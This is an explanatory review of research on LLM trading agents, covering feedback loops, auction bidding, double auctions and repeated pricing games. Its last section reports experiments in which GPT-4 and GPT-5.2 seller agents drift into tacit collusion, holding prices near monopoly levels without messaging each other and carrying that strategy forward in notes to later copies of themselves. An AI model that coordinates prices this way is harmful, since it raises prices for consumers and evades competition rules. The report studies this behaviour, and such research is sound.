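# How LLM agents interact in automated markets, and how predictable the results are

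## LLM agents, markets and the claim about predictability

An LLM agent in a market is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read market information and choose actions such as bids, orders or prices. When several agents trade in the same market, they create a feedback loop, in which each agent reacts to prices the others helped set and so changes the prices they see next. Markets of human traders have always had feedback loops too, but LLM agents may be copies of the same few models, and central bankers and researchers have begun to ask whether anyone can still forecast such markets, or intervene when they go wrong.

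The research is young and growing fast. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 studies from a search that ran to September 2026. In 80 of them, a system placed trades and the researchers measured the results. Those 80 include backtests, in which an agent trades against recorded historical prices. A backtest can show whether an agent would have made money, but not how its orders would have changed prices. The question of predictability concerns experiments in which the agents' own actions set the price.

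### One round, from prompt to price

Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a simulated stock market of this kind and printed one agent's round in full. The agent's system prompt, a standing instruction that fixes its role, is one sentence describing it as a speculator who tries to profit from market inefficiencies. A second prompt lists the last price of $29, the prices and volumes of recent rounds, the agent's 10,000 shares and $988,500 in cash, an expected dividend of $1.40 a round and an interest rate of 5%.

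The prompt also lists the waiting orders, which make up the order book. An order is an instruction to buy or sell a given quantity. A market order trades immediately at the best available price, while a limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept and waits if nobody meets it. In the example, the highest offer to buy (the bid) was $28 and the lowest offer to sell (the ask) was $29, with 4,400 shares for sale at $29 and another 1,000 at $29.50.

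The model replied in structured text that the trading software could read. It divided $1.40 by 5% to estimate the share's fundamental value at $28. Fundamental value is what an asset is worth given the income it will pay, as distinct from its current price. The model forecast that the price would stay around $29 and placed a limit order to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50.

Lopez-Lira used a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both submit orders, to turn the agents' replies into trades. The software shuffles the agents' submissions, adds the limit orders to the book and matches market orders with each other. It then fills any remaining market orders from the book, taking the best price first and, at equal prices, the earliest order first.

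Suppose another agent sends a market order to buy 5,000 shares and no market order to sell arrives to match it. The agent buys the 4,400 shares offered at $29 and then 600 at $29.50. The last price, now $29.50, goes into every agent's next prompt. An agent instructed to follow trends may treat it as a reason to buy, although nobody has learned anything new about the dividend.

Other experiments change what goes into the prompt:

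- In *Macro Control and Capability Evaluation of Black-Box World Models* (2026), agents in the news condition receive the day's public news, write a short interpretation and search the previous week's stories before trading starts. They may then place at most one order per round.
- *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) uses a barer market. Each agent sees the standing bid and ask, the market's history, its own past actions and a reservation price, which is the most a buyer may pay or the least a seller may accept.
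- In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), each agent keeps two private text files, one for plans and one for lessons, and updates both before it trades. An old price can therefore reach a new decision twice, once as a number in the price history and once through the notes the agent wrote about it.

### Rule-based programs and people

Trading firms used automated programs long before LLMs. A simple one might buy whenever the price falls a set percentage below its recent average. It places the same order every time it gets the same inputs, and anyone with the code can work out that order in advance.

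An LLM agent has no such rule to inspect. Its instructions are in ordinary language, and Lopez-Lira points out that the same model with the same market data can trade in fundamentally different ways when the system prompt changes from, say, value investor to market maker. The model's output is also partly random, and experimenters adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature. They can fix the starting point of the random draws (the "seed"), but del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, note that even this does not guarantee identical output with OpenAI's models. In the hybrid agents of *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025), the LLM supplies the intention to trade and a conventional formula sets the order's price.

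Human traders are not rule-based either, so LLM agents must differ from them in other ways. Lopez-Lira reports that his agents kept to their assigned strategy even when it lost them money, whereas a person trading their own savings would presumably stop at some point. LLM agents may also be less varied than people. The agents that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues studied used a narrower range of forecasting strategies than human participants had, though these were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in spring 2024, models that are now several generations old. Speed is a less clear difference. Lopez-Lira ran his market in separate rounds because LLMs responded too slowly to trade in real time, which a simple rule-based program can do.

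### Positive and negative feedback

The clearest example of a price loop is a laboratory experiment that Heemeijer and colleagues published in 2009 with human participants. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues later repeated it with LLM agents. Six participants forecast the next price of a good 50 times. They never see one another's forecasts, and they earn more the more accurate their own forecasts are. The average of their forecasts, plus a little random noise, determines the price.

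In one version of the market, a higher average forecast raises the price:

price = 20/21 × (average forecast + 3)

This is positive feedback, which pushes a price further in the direction it has already moved. It resembles a stock market, where traders who expect a rise buy, and their buying lifts the price. In the other version, a higher average forecast lowers the price:

price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast)

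This is negative feedback, which pushes the price back. In farming, the usual example, growers who expect a high price plant more, and the extra supply brings the price down.

Both markets have the same equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own strategy. If all six participants forecast 60, the price is 60, and anyone who alone forecasts a different number is less accurate.

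Suppose an outside event raises the price from 60 to 64. The table shows what the equations give over three rounds, without the noise, for two types of agent. The first type uses the last price as its forecast. The second expects the last change to repeat, so a move from 60 to 64 gives a forecast of 68.

| Round | Positive feedback, agents repeat the last price | Positive feedback, agents extend the last change | Negative feedback, agents repeat the last price |
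|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.8 | 67.6 | 56.2 |
| 2 | 63.6 | 70.7 | 63.6 |
| 3 | 63.5 | 73.1 | 56.5 |

When agents repeat the last price under positive feedback, the price drifts back towards 60, closing about 5% of the gap each round. When they extend the trend, the price keeps climbing without further news, peaks near 76 in the sixth round, then falls, eventually below 60. So a bubble takes both positive feedback and agents who base their forecasts on price changes.

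Payments can also reward a shared mistake for several rounds under positive feedback, whereas under negative feedback they penalise it immediately. In the positive-feedback market, an agent that extends the trend forecasts 68 in the first round, sees a price of 67.6 and earns about 1,296 of a possible 1,300 points, even though the price is moving away from what the good is worth. An agent in the negative-feedback market forecasts 64, sees a price of 56.2 and earns nothing, because the payment rule gives zero for any miss of 7 or more.

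### What the claim compares

The claim is that feedback loops in markets are harder to predict when LLM agents interact with each other than when they interact with people.

Official warnings are usually looser than this. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that agents which respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. The Next Web's article *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) added a comparison with people, arguing that human herds are slow and uneven because people hesitate and panic at different speeds, whereas similar agents could all move at once. That is plausible, but it concerns the size and speed of price swings rather than their predictability. In one respect, a crowd that always does the same thing is easier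 to forecast than one whose members disagree.

A direct test needs to compare a market of only LLM agents with a market of LLM agents and people. Most experiments instead compare an all-LLM market with an all-human one, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did with their six agents and Heemeijer's six people. This shows how agents differ from people when each group trades among its own kind, but not what happens when they trade with each other. The results of a mixed market may not fall halfway between those of the all-LLM and all-human markets.

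The trend-extending example shows why. If a person who forecasts 60 every time replaces one of the six agents, the price peaks at 66.9 in the second round instead of about 76 in the sixth, which removes more than half of the bubble. If the person extends the trend as the agents do, the replacement changes nothing. People's effect on a loop depends on which people take part and how they react to prices that agents have made, and researchers cannot learn this from an all-human market.

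### Four meanings of "predictable"

"Predictable" is doing a lot of work in this debate. It can mean any of the following:

- Theory gives the right average outcome. In the forecasting market, that would be an average price near 60.
- Reruns agree. The same market, started again from the same point, ends up in roughly the same place.
- Past behaviour still holds after a model or a rival changes.
- People have time to see a problem and act.

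Agreement between reruns is separate from the accuracy of the theory. Suppose the theory predicts a price of 60. If the price settled at 70 in every rerun, the reruns would agree perfectly but the theory would be wrong. If half the runs ended at 40 and half at 80, the theory would be right on average but of little use to anyone trading in a single run. Live markets happen only once, so only experiments can directly measure agreement between reruns.

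Robustness to change is the meaning of predictability most obviously linked to how firms buy AI. A population of human traders turns over gradually, but a supplier can update a model for all its customers at about the same time. According to 凤凰网's *英国央行调查* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the *Financial Times*, only 24% of surveyed UK financial institutions said they understood their third-party AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' safety assurances. A firm that relies on its supplier in this way could have years of records of its agent's trading and still not know whether the agent will trade the same way after the next update.

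How much time people have to act has little to do with how well they can forecast events. They could see a crash coming and still be too slow to stop it, while a surprise that unfolds over a week may do no harm. Older automated trading, without LLMs, was already fast enough to cause this problem in the 2010 Flash Crash, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour. Breeden expects the difficulty to grow, and said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic".

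### How far firms have deployed agents

The best figures on current use are British. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and published on October 26, gathered responses from 196 firms. Of these, 105 completed the full version with detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown for that smaller group:

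| What the agents may do | Share of full-survey respondents |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The shares overlap because one firm can use several kinds of agent. With 105 firms, 2% is about two firms. The most common agents were for office productivity and coding, so the 80% is not a figure about trading. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for sensitive activities such as executing trades or initiating payments. The firms reported the data themselves, and the regulators present it as evidence about the firms that took part, which may not be typical of the sector.

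JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, 凤凰网 reports. In June Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. In November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). But the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics". The Bank is helping to build simulated markets to study the problem.

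Few LLM agents trade on their own authority, so there is hardly any record of live markets in which they trade mainly with each other. Nearly all the evidence on the claim therefore comes from simulations and laboratory markets, often with a handful of agents, a single asset and trading in separate rounds. These experiments can show that a loop is possible and what triggers it, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would occur, or how large it would grow, in a market with thousands of participants.

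## How LLMs bid in simple auctions

Auctions are the easiest markets for checking an agent's behaviour, because theory often gives the exact bid the agent should make and researchers can measure the error in dollars. They also show when a feedback loop can form, because in the simplest auctions an agent has almost no reason to react to other agents.

### Three formats and the bids theory recommends

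In a private-value auction, each bidder has their own value for the item and knows it exactly. Most of the experiments use one of three formats:

- In a first-price auction, everyone submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins and pays that bid.
- In a second-price auction, the highest sealed bid also wins, but the winner pays the second-highest bid.
- In an ascending clock auction, the price rises in small steps, and at each step every remaining bidder chooses whether to stay or leave for good. The last one left wins, at the price where the final rival dropped out.

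A bidder in a second-price auction should bid their value, v, because their bid determines only whether they win, and the highest rival bid sets the price they pay. If the item is worth $30 to them, bidding $35 changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is between $30 and $35, and then they win but overpay. Bidding $25 changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is between $25 and $30, and then they miss an item they could have bought at a profit. Economists call bidding v a dominant strategy because it is best whatever the rivals do. By the same reasoning, the best strategy in the clock auction is to stay in until the price reaches v.

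First-price auctions are harder. Bidding v guarantees a profit of zero, so a bidder has to "shade", or bid less than v, and accept a lower chance of winning in return for a larger profit. If there are n bidders, each value is equally likely to fall anywhere from zero up to some maximum, and everyone cares only about average profit, the equilibrium bid is

bid = (n − 1)/n × v

With three bidders this is two-thirds of v, and with ten it is 90%.

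### Why rivals hardly matter

Consider three bidders in a first-price auction, with values anywhere from $0 to $49. One of them, an agent with value v, is choosing its bid b. Suppose each rival bids a fixed fraction a of their own value. Rival bids then spread evenly between zero and 49a, so the chance that b beats one rival is b/49a and the chance that it beats both is the square of that. The agent's expected profit is

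(v − b) × b² / (49a)²

The rivals' fraction appears only in the denominator, so it changes the agent's expected profit but not which bid maximises it. The best bid maximises (v − b)b², whose slope, 2vb − 3b², is zero when b = 2v/3.

For an agent with a value of $30, the best bid is therefore $20, whether its rivals bid their full values or 80% of them. It earns $1.67 on average in the first case and $2.60 in the second.

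This no longer holds when 2v/3 is above anything the rivals would bid. If they bid half their values, they never go above $24.50, so an agent with a value of $45 has no reason to bid $30. The best bid can also change if rivals do not bid a fixed fraction of their values. Still, an agent in a one-shot private-value auction sees no prices before it bids, and its best bid stays the same over a wide range of rival behaviour, so there is little room for feedback.

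Two obvious changes to an auction would create more interaction between agents. If the item had the same uncertain value for everyone, agents could learn about that value from rivals' bids. If the auction were repeated, they could also react to what happened last time.

### Five models in seven settings

The broadest test of LLM bidding is *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; last revised September 2026). The researchers tested whether LLMs could stand in for people when someone is designing an auction. LLMs are attractive for this because they are cheaper: the experiments with GPT-4o cost under $400, against roughly $15,000 for a comparable human study. The experiments also created small markets of AI agents, since all three bidders in each auction ran on the same model, but studying such markets was not their purpose.

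The study tested five models. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash are large models from 2024 and early 2025 that answer without extended reasoning. GPT-5-mini, from August 2025, reasons at length before answering. Llama-3-8B is a small model with openly available weights. Each bidder received the rules, its value for the item and an instruction to maximise expected profit, then bid in a single auction with no record of earlier ones.

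To compare auction formats, Shah and colleagues measured how far each bid was above or below the equilibrium bid, then divided the average distance by the average equilibrium bid. A score of 10% means that bids were off, on average, by a tenth of the average equilibrium bid. The human scores are less precise because the researchers had to reconstruct them from summary statistics in older published experiments.

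The table gives the scores for the five private-value settings. In three of them the values are related, meaning they share a common component, so a bidder with a high value is likely to face rivals with high values too. Bidders can see when rivals leave an open clock auction but not a closed one. A dash marks settings with fewer than 30 usable bids.

| Setting | People | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama-3-8B |
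|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, independent values | 24.8% | 0.1% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 24.1% | 38.2% |
| Second-price, independent values | 5.6% | 0.2% | 8.7% | 3.0% | 9.7% | 54.9% |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3% | 1.4% | 10.7% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 53.1% |
| Closed clock, related values | 5.8% | – | 0.5% | 1.3% | – | – |
| Open clock, related values | 3.5% | – | 0.8% | – | 5.7% | – |

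GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly at equilibrium in all three sealed-bid settings. It has no results for the clock auction because it gave the correct strategy outright instead of completing the step-by-step procedure, so there were no bids to score.

The three older large models reproduced the human ranking of the formats fairly well. They did worse in first-price than in second-price auctions and better with a clock than with sealed bids wherever there were enough data to tell. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten pairs of private-value settings were in the same order as for humans. Shah and colleagues conclude that such models could help a designer predict which of two formats people will find harder, but not the size or direction of people's errors.

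That seems right for their purpose, but for markets of agents I would put more weight on how quickly the pattern disappeared. GPT-5-mini made too few errors in private-value auctions to rank, and Llama-3-8B reversed the order seen in humans.

### One habit, two opposite errors

People tend to bid too much in second-price auctions. In the 1993 experiment that Shah and colleagues used as their benchmark, 67% of human bids were above value and 6% were below. Most of the LLMs that deviated tended to bid too low instead. Among bids that were off by more than 2%, about 81% of GPT-4o's were too low, as were 94% of Llama-3-8B's and all of Gemini's. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the exception, as about two-thirds of its bids in this group were too high. In first-price auctions, however, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini mostly bid more than the equilibrium amount.

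Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, offer a simple explanation, at least for GPT-4o. They asked each bidder to write a short plan before bidding, and the most common plan in second-price auctions was to bid a little under value to keep a profit margin. This is sensible when the winner pays their own bid, but GPT-4o did it whatever the payment rule. It bid on average 82% of its value in first-price auctions and 88% in second-price ones. With three bidders it should have bid 67% and 100%, so it bid too high in first-price auctions and too low in second-price ones. It also bid 88% in third-price auctions, where theory recommends bidding above value.

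Bidding too high in a first-price auction is not very expensive for the bidder. If all three bidders bid 82% of their values, each gives up about 18% of the profit it could expect if it alone switched to bidding two-thirds. The seller has more reason to worry in a second-price auction. If every bidder bids 88% of its value, the bidder with the highest value still wins, but the price is always 12% lower than theory predicts.

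Theory predicts the wrong price in these auctions, but someone who knew how GPT-4o usually bids could forecast its bids well. Zhu and colleagues found that about 40% of the written plans in sealed second-price auctions were exact duplicates of another plan by the same model with the same prompt and value. When a plan named a dollar amount, the bid was nearly always close to it.

### The same auction, described differently

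*Engineering Simplicity* mainly examines whether a different interface can improve an agent's bids. Zhu and colleagues compared a sealed second-price auction with a clock version, using three bidders with values from $0 to $49. The table shows how far the average bid was from the bidder's value.

| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
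| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models improved, and the errors of $10 to $20 that appeared in the sealed bids largely disappeared. The clock made the decision easier without giving bidders extra information, since they could not see when their rivals had left. A bidder with a value of $30 who sees a price of $20 can leave now and earn nothing, or stay until $30 and earn nothing at worst. The bidder doesn't need to imagine what the rivals might do. The economist Shengwu Li, who had human bidders in mind, called auctions with this property "obviously strategy-proof" in 2017.

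Better instructions also helped when bidders still had to submit a single sealed bid. With the standard description of the rules, bids were too high or too low by an average of about $3.20, compared with the bidder's value. A prompt that described what happens if the bidder wins or loses reduced the average error to $1.29. A shorter prompt, which explained that the bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what the bidder pays, reduced it to $1.95. Both effects were statistically significant as planned comparisons, but fell just short of the usual threshold when Zhu and colleagues corrected for all 20 prompts tested.

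Asking bidders to think about what their rivals would do raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93. A second-price auction gives a bidder no reason to respond to its rivals, but a prompt can make it respond anyway, which could create feedback between bidders. Someone who writes "consider your competitors carefully" into an agent's instructions may not realize that it can make the agent bid less accurately.

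The bidders' written plans were a poor guide to which prompts improved their bids. Bidders in all four model families did better after reading that a bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, but none of their 600 plans repeated this principle. A prompt asking them to consider the worst case raised the share of plans mentioning worst cases from 2% to 43%, but did not detectably improve the bids. Anyone checking an agent after changing its instructions should therefore look at its bids as well as its explanations.

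Zhu and colleagues chose these four models partly because they still made mistakes. They also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were off by an average of 3 cents when given the standard description. That result alone would suggest that private-value bidding is a solved problem.

But rewording the payment rule made some models bid less accurately. Under the new wording, the winner pays a "price to win" equal to the highest bid by any other player, which is the same as the second-price rule. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding its exact value to missing it by $8.70 on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24.

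Many of Claude Sonnet 5's plans went wrong by correctly deriving the equilibrium bid for a first-price auction when the auction was of a different type. With three bidders, that formula sets each bid a third below the bidder's value, or about $8.20 below an average value of $24.50, so the model probably made the same mistake in nearly every auction with this wording.

I find this the most worrying result in the private-value experiments. Greater accuracy under one set of instructions did not make behaviour more robust to another. Under the original wording, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5 both bid perfectly, so nobody could have told them apart by their bids, or predicted from even a long record how they would bid under the new wording. The older models made errors, but their bidding showed no detectable overall change.

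### When nobody knows what the item is worth

In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only an estimate of that value. Drilling rights are the standard example, since the oil in the ground is the same whoever extracts it. The bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win, and bidders who ignore this often pay too much, a problem known as the winner's curse.

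In Shah and colleagues' basic common-value setting, the true value lies between $20 and $29 and each estimate can be off by up to $20 in either direction. With n bidders, the highest estimate is too high by an average of

20 × (n − 1)/(n + 1)

This is $10 with three bidders and $15 with seven. Extra competition here is a reason to trust one's own estimate less, though it might also seem like a reason to bid higher.

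GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly with private values but made substantial errors in this setting. Its deviation score was 30.2% in first-price auctions and 14.8% in second-price ones. These scores use a different scale from the private-value ones and rest on only 30 bids each, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The other models did worse, scoring 54% to 60% in first-price auctions and 27% to 41% in second-price ones.

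Winners' profits are easier to interpret, because they do not depend on a theoretical benchmark. Shah and colleagues measured them for GPT-4o with different numbers of bidders:

| Bidders | First-price: average profit | First-price: winners in profit | Second-price: average profit | Second-price: winners in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −$2.54 | 24% | $1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −$4.40 | 6% | $0.07 | 46% |
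| 6 | −$5.46 | 4% | −$2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −$5.55 | 0% | −$2.83 | 12% |

The second-price rule reduces the winner's curse because the winner pays the second-highest bid, which is slightly less optimistic. With enough bidders, though, winners lose money under both rules, as human winners did in comparable first-price experiments in the 1980s.

Common values also make a bidder's best strategy depend on its rivals. For example, two bidders in a second-price auction each see a different one of two hidden numbers between $0 and $100, and the item is worth the sum. If both always bid double the number they see, neither can do better by changing strategy. A bidder who sees $40 bids $80. If the rival bids almost the same, the rival has also seen about $40, so the item is worth about $80, which is also what the winner pays.

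Now suppose the rival starts bidding triple its number. A rival bid of nearly $80 then means its number is only about $27, so the item is worth $67 and winning it loses about $13. The best response is to bid only 1.5 times one's own number, or $60. But once one bidder lowers its bids this way, tripling becomes the other's best strategy, even though it was reckless before the opponent adjusted.

Both patterns are equilibria, and which one two agents reach could depend on which of them bid aggressively first. The earlier private-value example had no such dependence, since $20 was the best bid across a wide range of rival behaviour. The adjustment requires bidders to learn how their rivals behave, so a single auction between strangers would not produce it.

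*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, examines this kind of dependence in LLM agents. It tested ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents in common-value auctions against opponents that either followed equilibrium strategies or simulated human bidding. The LLM agents deviated systematically from equilibrium. When valuations were high, they shaded their bids somewhat but still bid aggressively enough to suffer the winner's curse. At low valuations, they didn't allow enough for the chance that the item was worth more than it seemed.

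Equilibrium bidding was not always the best response to these agents, particularly when they bid aggressively. It did even worse in larger auctions and when the item's value was more uncertain. This is consistent with economic theory, since an equilibrium strategy is only guaranteed to be best when the other bidders also play equilibrium strategies. A bidder facing LLM agents therefore needs to know how those particular agents behave, and would have to find out again if their owners switched models.

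The study describes its subject as competition between humans and AI, but its human bidders were all simulated. This is a reasonable way to explore how an LLM's mistakes affect its opponents. However, simulated bidders respond only as their designers specified, so they cannot show how real people would respond after losing several auctions to an aggressive agent.

### Reacting to earlier bids

The evidence is mixed on whether LLM agents learn from the results of repeated auctions. Shah and colleagues had GPT-4o bid in 15 consecutive private-value auctions, with a record of all earlier bids and its own profits in the prompt. In first-price auctions, its average deviation was 25.2% in both the first five rounds and the last five. Its bidding did not improve in second-price auctions either. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, by contrast, found that feedback on past outcomes made the winner's curse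 less severe in common-value auctions.

These results do not necessarily conflict, because the models and auctions differ. One possible explanation for the difference is that overpaying produces a visible loss, whereas bidding slightly too little in a private-value auction often has no visible consequence. If so, agents might correct errors that cause visible losses but keep making the others indefinitely.

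*Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced AucArena, a simulated auction house that sells ten items one after another to bidders with fixed budgets. Agents revised their plans after each sale, since a rival who had just spent heavily had less left to bid on the next item. The experiment also gave bidders estimates of the items' value that were 10% too high, to test whether they would overpay. GPT-4 was the strongest LLM overall, but a simple program that made minimum raises up to a fixed limit beat most of the LLMs in most settings. These models are now very old, and the result is mainly useful as a reminder that an agent should have to beat a simple rule before it is credited with strategy.

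Bidders can also react within a single auction. Shah and colleagues simulated an eBay-style sale in which three bidders each give the platform a maximum bid, and the platform raises the visible price only as far as needed to keep the leader ahead. Bidders could raise their maximum in any of ten periods. With a hard close, the auction always ended after the tenth period. With a soft close, a last-period bid that changed the leader added another period.

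The winner made its decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 63% of the hard-close auctions (19 of 30) and 7% of the soft-close ones (2 of 30). The median decisive bid came in the tenth period under a hard close and between the fifth and sixth under a soft close. Bidding late makes sense when rivals will have no chance to respond, but a soft close gives them one by extending the auction. Field studies found the same contrast between eBay, which used a hard close, and early Amazon auctions, which used a soft one.

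### When both sides make offers

An agent in a double auction has to decide whether to accept the current offer or wait for a better one, based on what it expects the other side to do. Theory predicts that trades will settle at the price where there are as many willing buyers as willing sellers. In classic experiments, human traders got close to this price within a few rounds, even though none of them knew it in advance.

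Jia and Yuan (2024), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, repeated one of those experiments with 22 GPT-4 agents. Average prices in the five rounds were between $2.02 and $2.20, near the predicted $2.00, but individual trades did not move steadily towards the prediction. Their measure of scatter rose from 4 in the first round to 20 in the second and ended at about 3. Jia and Yuan attributed this to a failure to adapt to past results, but luck is hard to rule out with only one series of five rounds.

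*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* repeated the experiment with newer models and a more realistic order book, running it ten times for each model. GPT-5.4-mini's prices partly converged, with their scatter around $2.00 falling from 27.6% of that price to 11.7% over five rounds. Its agents captured 91% of the possible gains from trade by the end. The larger GPT-5.4 did much worse. Its agents completed between 2.2 and 3.8 trades a round on average, when the efficient number was six, and captured as little as 36% of the gains.

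GPT-5.4's agents held out for better prices, often improving their offers by a single cent instead of accepting what the other side was offering. Each small improvement gives the other side a reason to keep waiting, so holding out might benefit one agent but can stall the market when every agent does it. The experiment shows that a more capable model does not necessarily produce a better-functioning market, though it was not a proper test of model size.

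The trading rules may matter just as much. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) gave four buyers and four sellers the same values and costs under five sets of rules. Agents captured 88.6% of the possible gains in a call market, where everyone submits a sealed offer and software matches them all at once. They captured 71.5% in a continuous double auction, where agents act in turn and can see standing offers, and 56.4% when they bargained in random pairs.

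The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Call market | Continuous double auction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.3% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 35.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8% | 81.4% |

Three of the four models, all but Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better when the software handled the matching and they had no standing offers to react to. Chupilkin's double auction gave each agent only one turn per period, which probably made it harder than a real market where traders can revise their offers.

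These failures make collusion harder to identify from prices. Regulators often treat prices that stay away from the competitive level as possible evidence of collusion, but *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* points out that agents may miss that level because they are bad at reaching it, without any coordination.

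## How repeated bidding leads agents to coordinate prices

When the same sellers compete repeatedly, a price cut in one round can lead rivals to cut their prices in the next. A seller that expects this may keep its price high, whereas a seller that will never face the same rivals again has little reason not to undercut them. Buyers that repeatedly bid against each other may keep their bids low for the same reason.

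Economists call it tacit collusion when prices stay away from the competitive level without an explicit agreement, and explicit collusion when competitors agree on prices, whether in person or by chat. Competition law mainly targets agreements, so it may not apply to firms that only watch each other's prices.

### Why undercutting may not pay

Suppose two agents sell similar products, both at a high price. One cuts its price and has a very good round. The other agent's next prompt shows the cut and its own lost sales, so it cuts too. The first agent's record now shows one good round followed by several poor ones, which gives it a reason to return to the high price and stay there, even though neither agent has sent a message.

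Whether the price cut is profitable depends on how much the seller cares about later rounds. In the market that most of these experiments use, each unit costs $1 to make, and some customers, but not all, switch to the cheaper seller. If both sellers maximise only the current round's profit, they charge $1.47 and earn about $22.30 each. A monopolist that owned both would charge $1.92 and earn about $33.80 from each product.

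Now suppose both charge $1.92 and one considers undercutting. Its best cut is to about $1.66, which earns it $41.20 for one round, a gain of $7.40. If the rival responds by charging the competitive price from then on, the undercutter loses $11.50 in every later round. Let δ be the weight a seller puts on next round's profit relative to this round's. The later losses add up to

11.50 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 11.50 × δ/(1 − δ)

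This exceeds the $7.40 gain when δ is above 0.39. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the general condition, which both sellers must meet:

δ ≥ (profit from undercutting − profit at the high price) / (profit from undercutting − competitive profit)

If the rival notices only one price cut in four, the threshold in this example rises from 0.39 to 0.72. With four sellers who notice every cut, the threshold is about 0.56, because an undercutter can take customers from three rivals instead of one.

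A seller that changes its price daily easily meets these thresholds, since tomorrow's profit is worth almost as much as today's. But meeting them only means that a high price can last. Patient sellers can also sustain the competitive price, or almost anything in between, so the theory can't predict which price a particular pair of agents will reach.

### Two GPT-4 sellers

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, which ran two GPT-4 agents in this market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw its production cost, both sellers' prices over the last 100 rounds, and its own sales and profits. It did not see the demand formula, could not send messages, and was not told that its rival was a program.

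Fish and colleagues gave the agents one of two prompt openings, with 21 runs of each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. One then repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the other reminded it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". When asked whether this was true, GPT-4 agents with either opening answered yes 20 times out of 20, so the reminder gave them no new information.

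Prices ended above the competitive level with both openings. They were much higher with the profit-focused opening, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly maximum. The table shows averages over the last 50 rounds for the other versions, including a later run with GPT-5.2.

| Market | Average price | Average profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | $1.47 | $22.30 |
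| GPT-4, undercutting reminder | $1.69 | $28.60 |
| GPT-4, undercutting reminder, told to prefer earlier profit | $1.69 | $28.30 |
| GPT-5.2, profit-focused opening | $1.79 | $27.20 |
| Monopoly benchmark | $1.92 | $33.80 |

In the third row, telling agents to prefer earlier profit did not change prices, although in theory it should lower δ and weaken collusion. The agents' notes mentioned price wars more often, perhaps simply because the instruction referred to the future. Keppo and colleagues did find the predicted effect when they set δ directly in the prompts. Two agents based on a version of DeepSeek-R1 charged $1.80 when δ was 0.95 and $1.47 when it was zero.

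If both sellers in the GPT-5.2 runs had charged $1.79 every time, each would have earned about $32.50. They earned $5 less, which suggests that prices varied a good deal between runs, between sellers or over time.

### Notes to a later copy

An LLM does not remember one round when it starts the next, so Fish and colleagues had each agent keep two files, one for plans and one for insights. They told each agent in the prompt that "a previous copy of yourself" had written the files. A worry the agent writes down in round 5 can still affect the price in round 50 if each copy keeps it in the files.

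Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers restarted the simulations from an early round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its insights. The next price was 3.9 cents higher on average than in the original run. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, the price was 3.8 cents lower.

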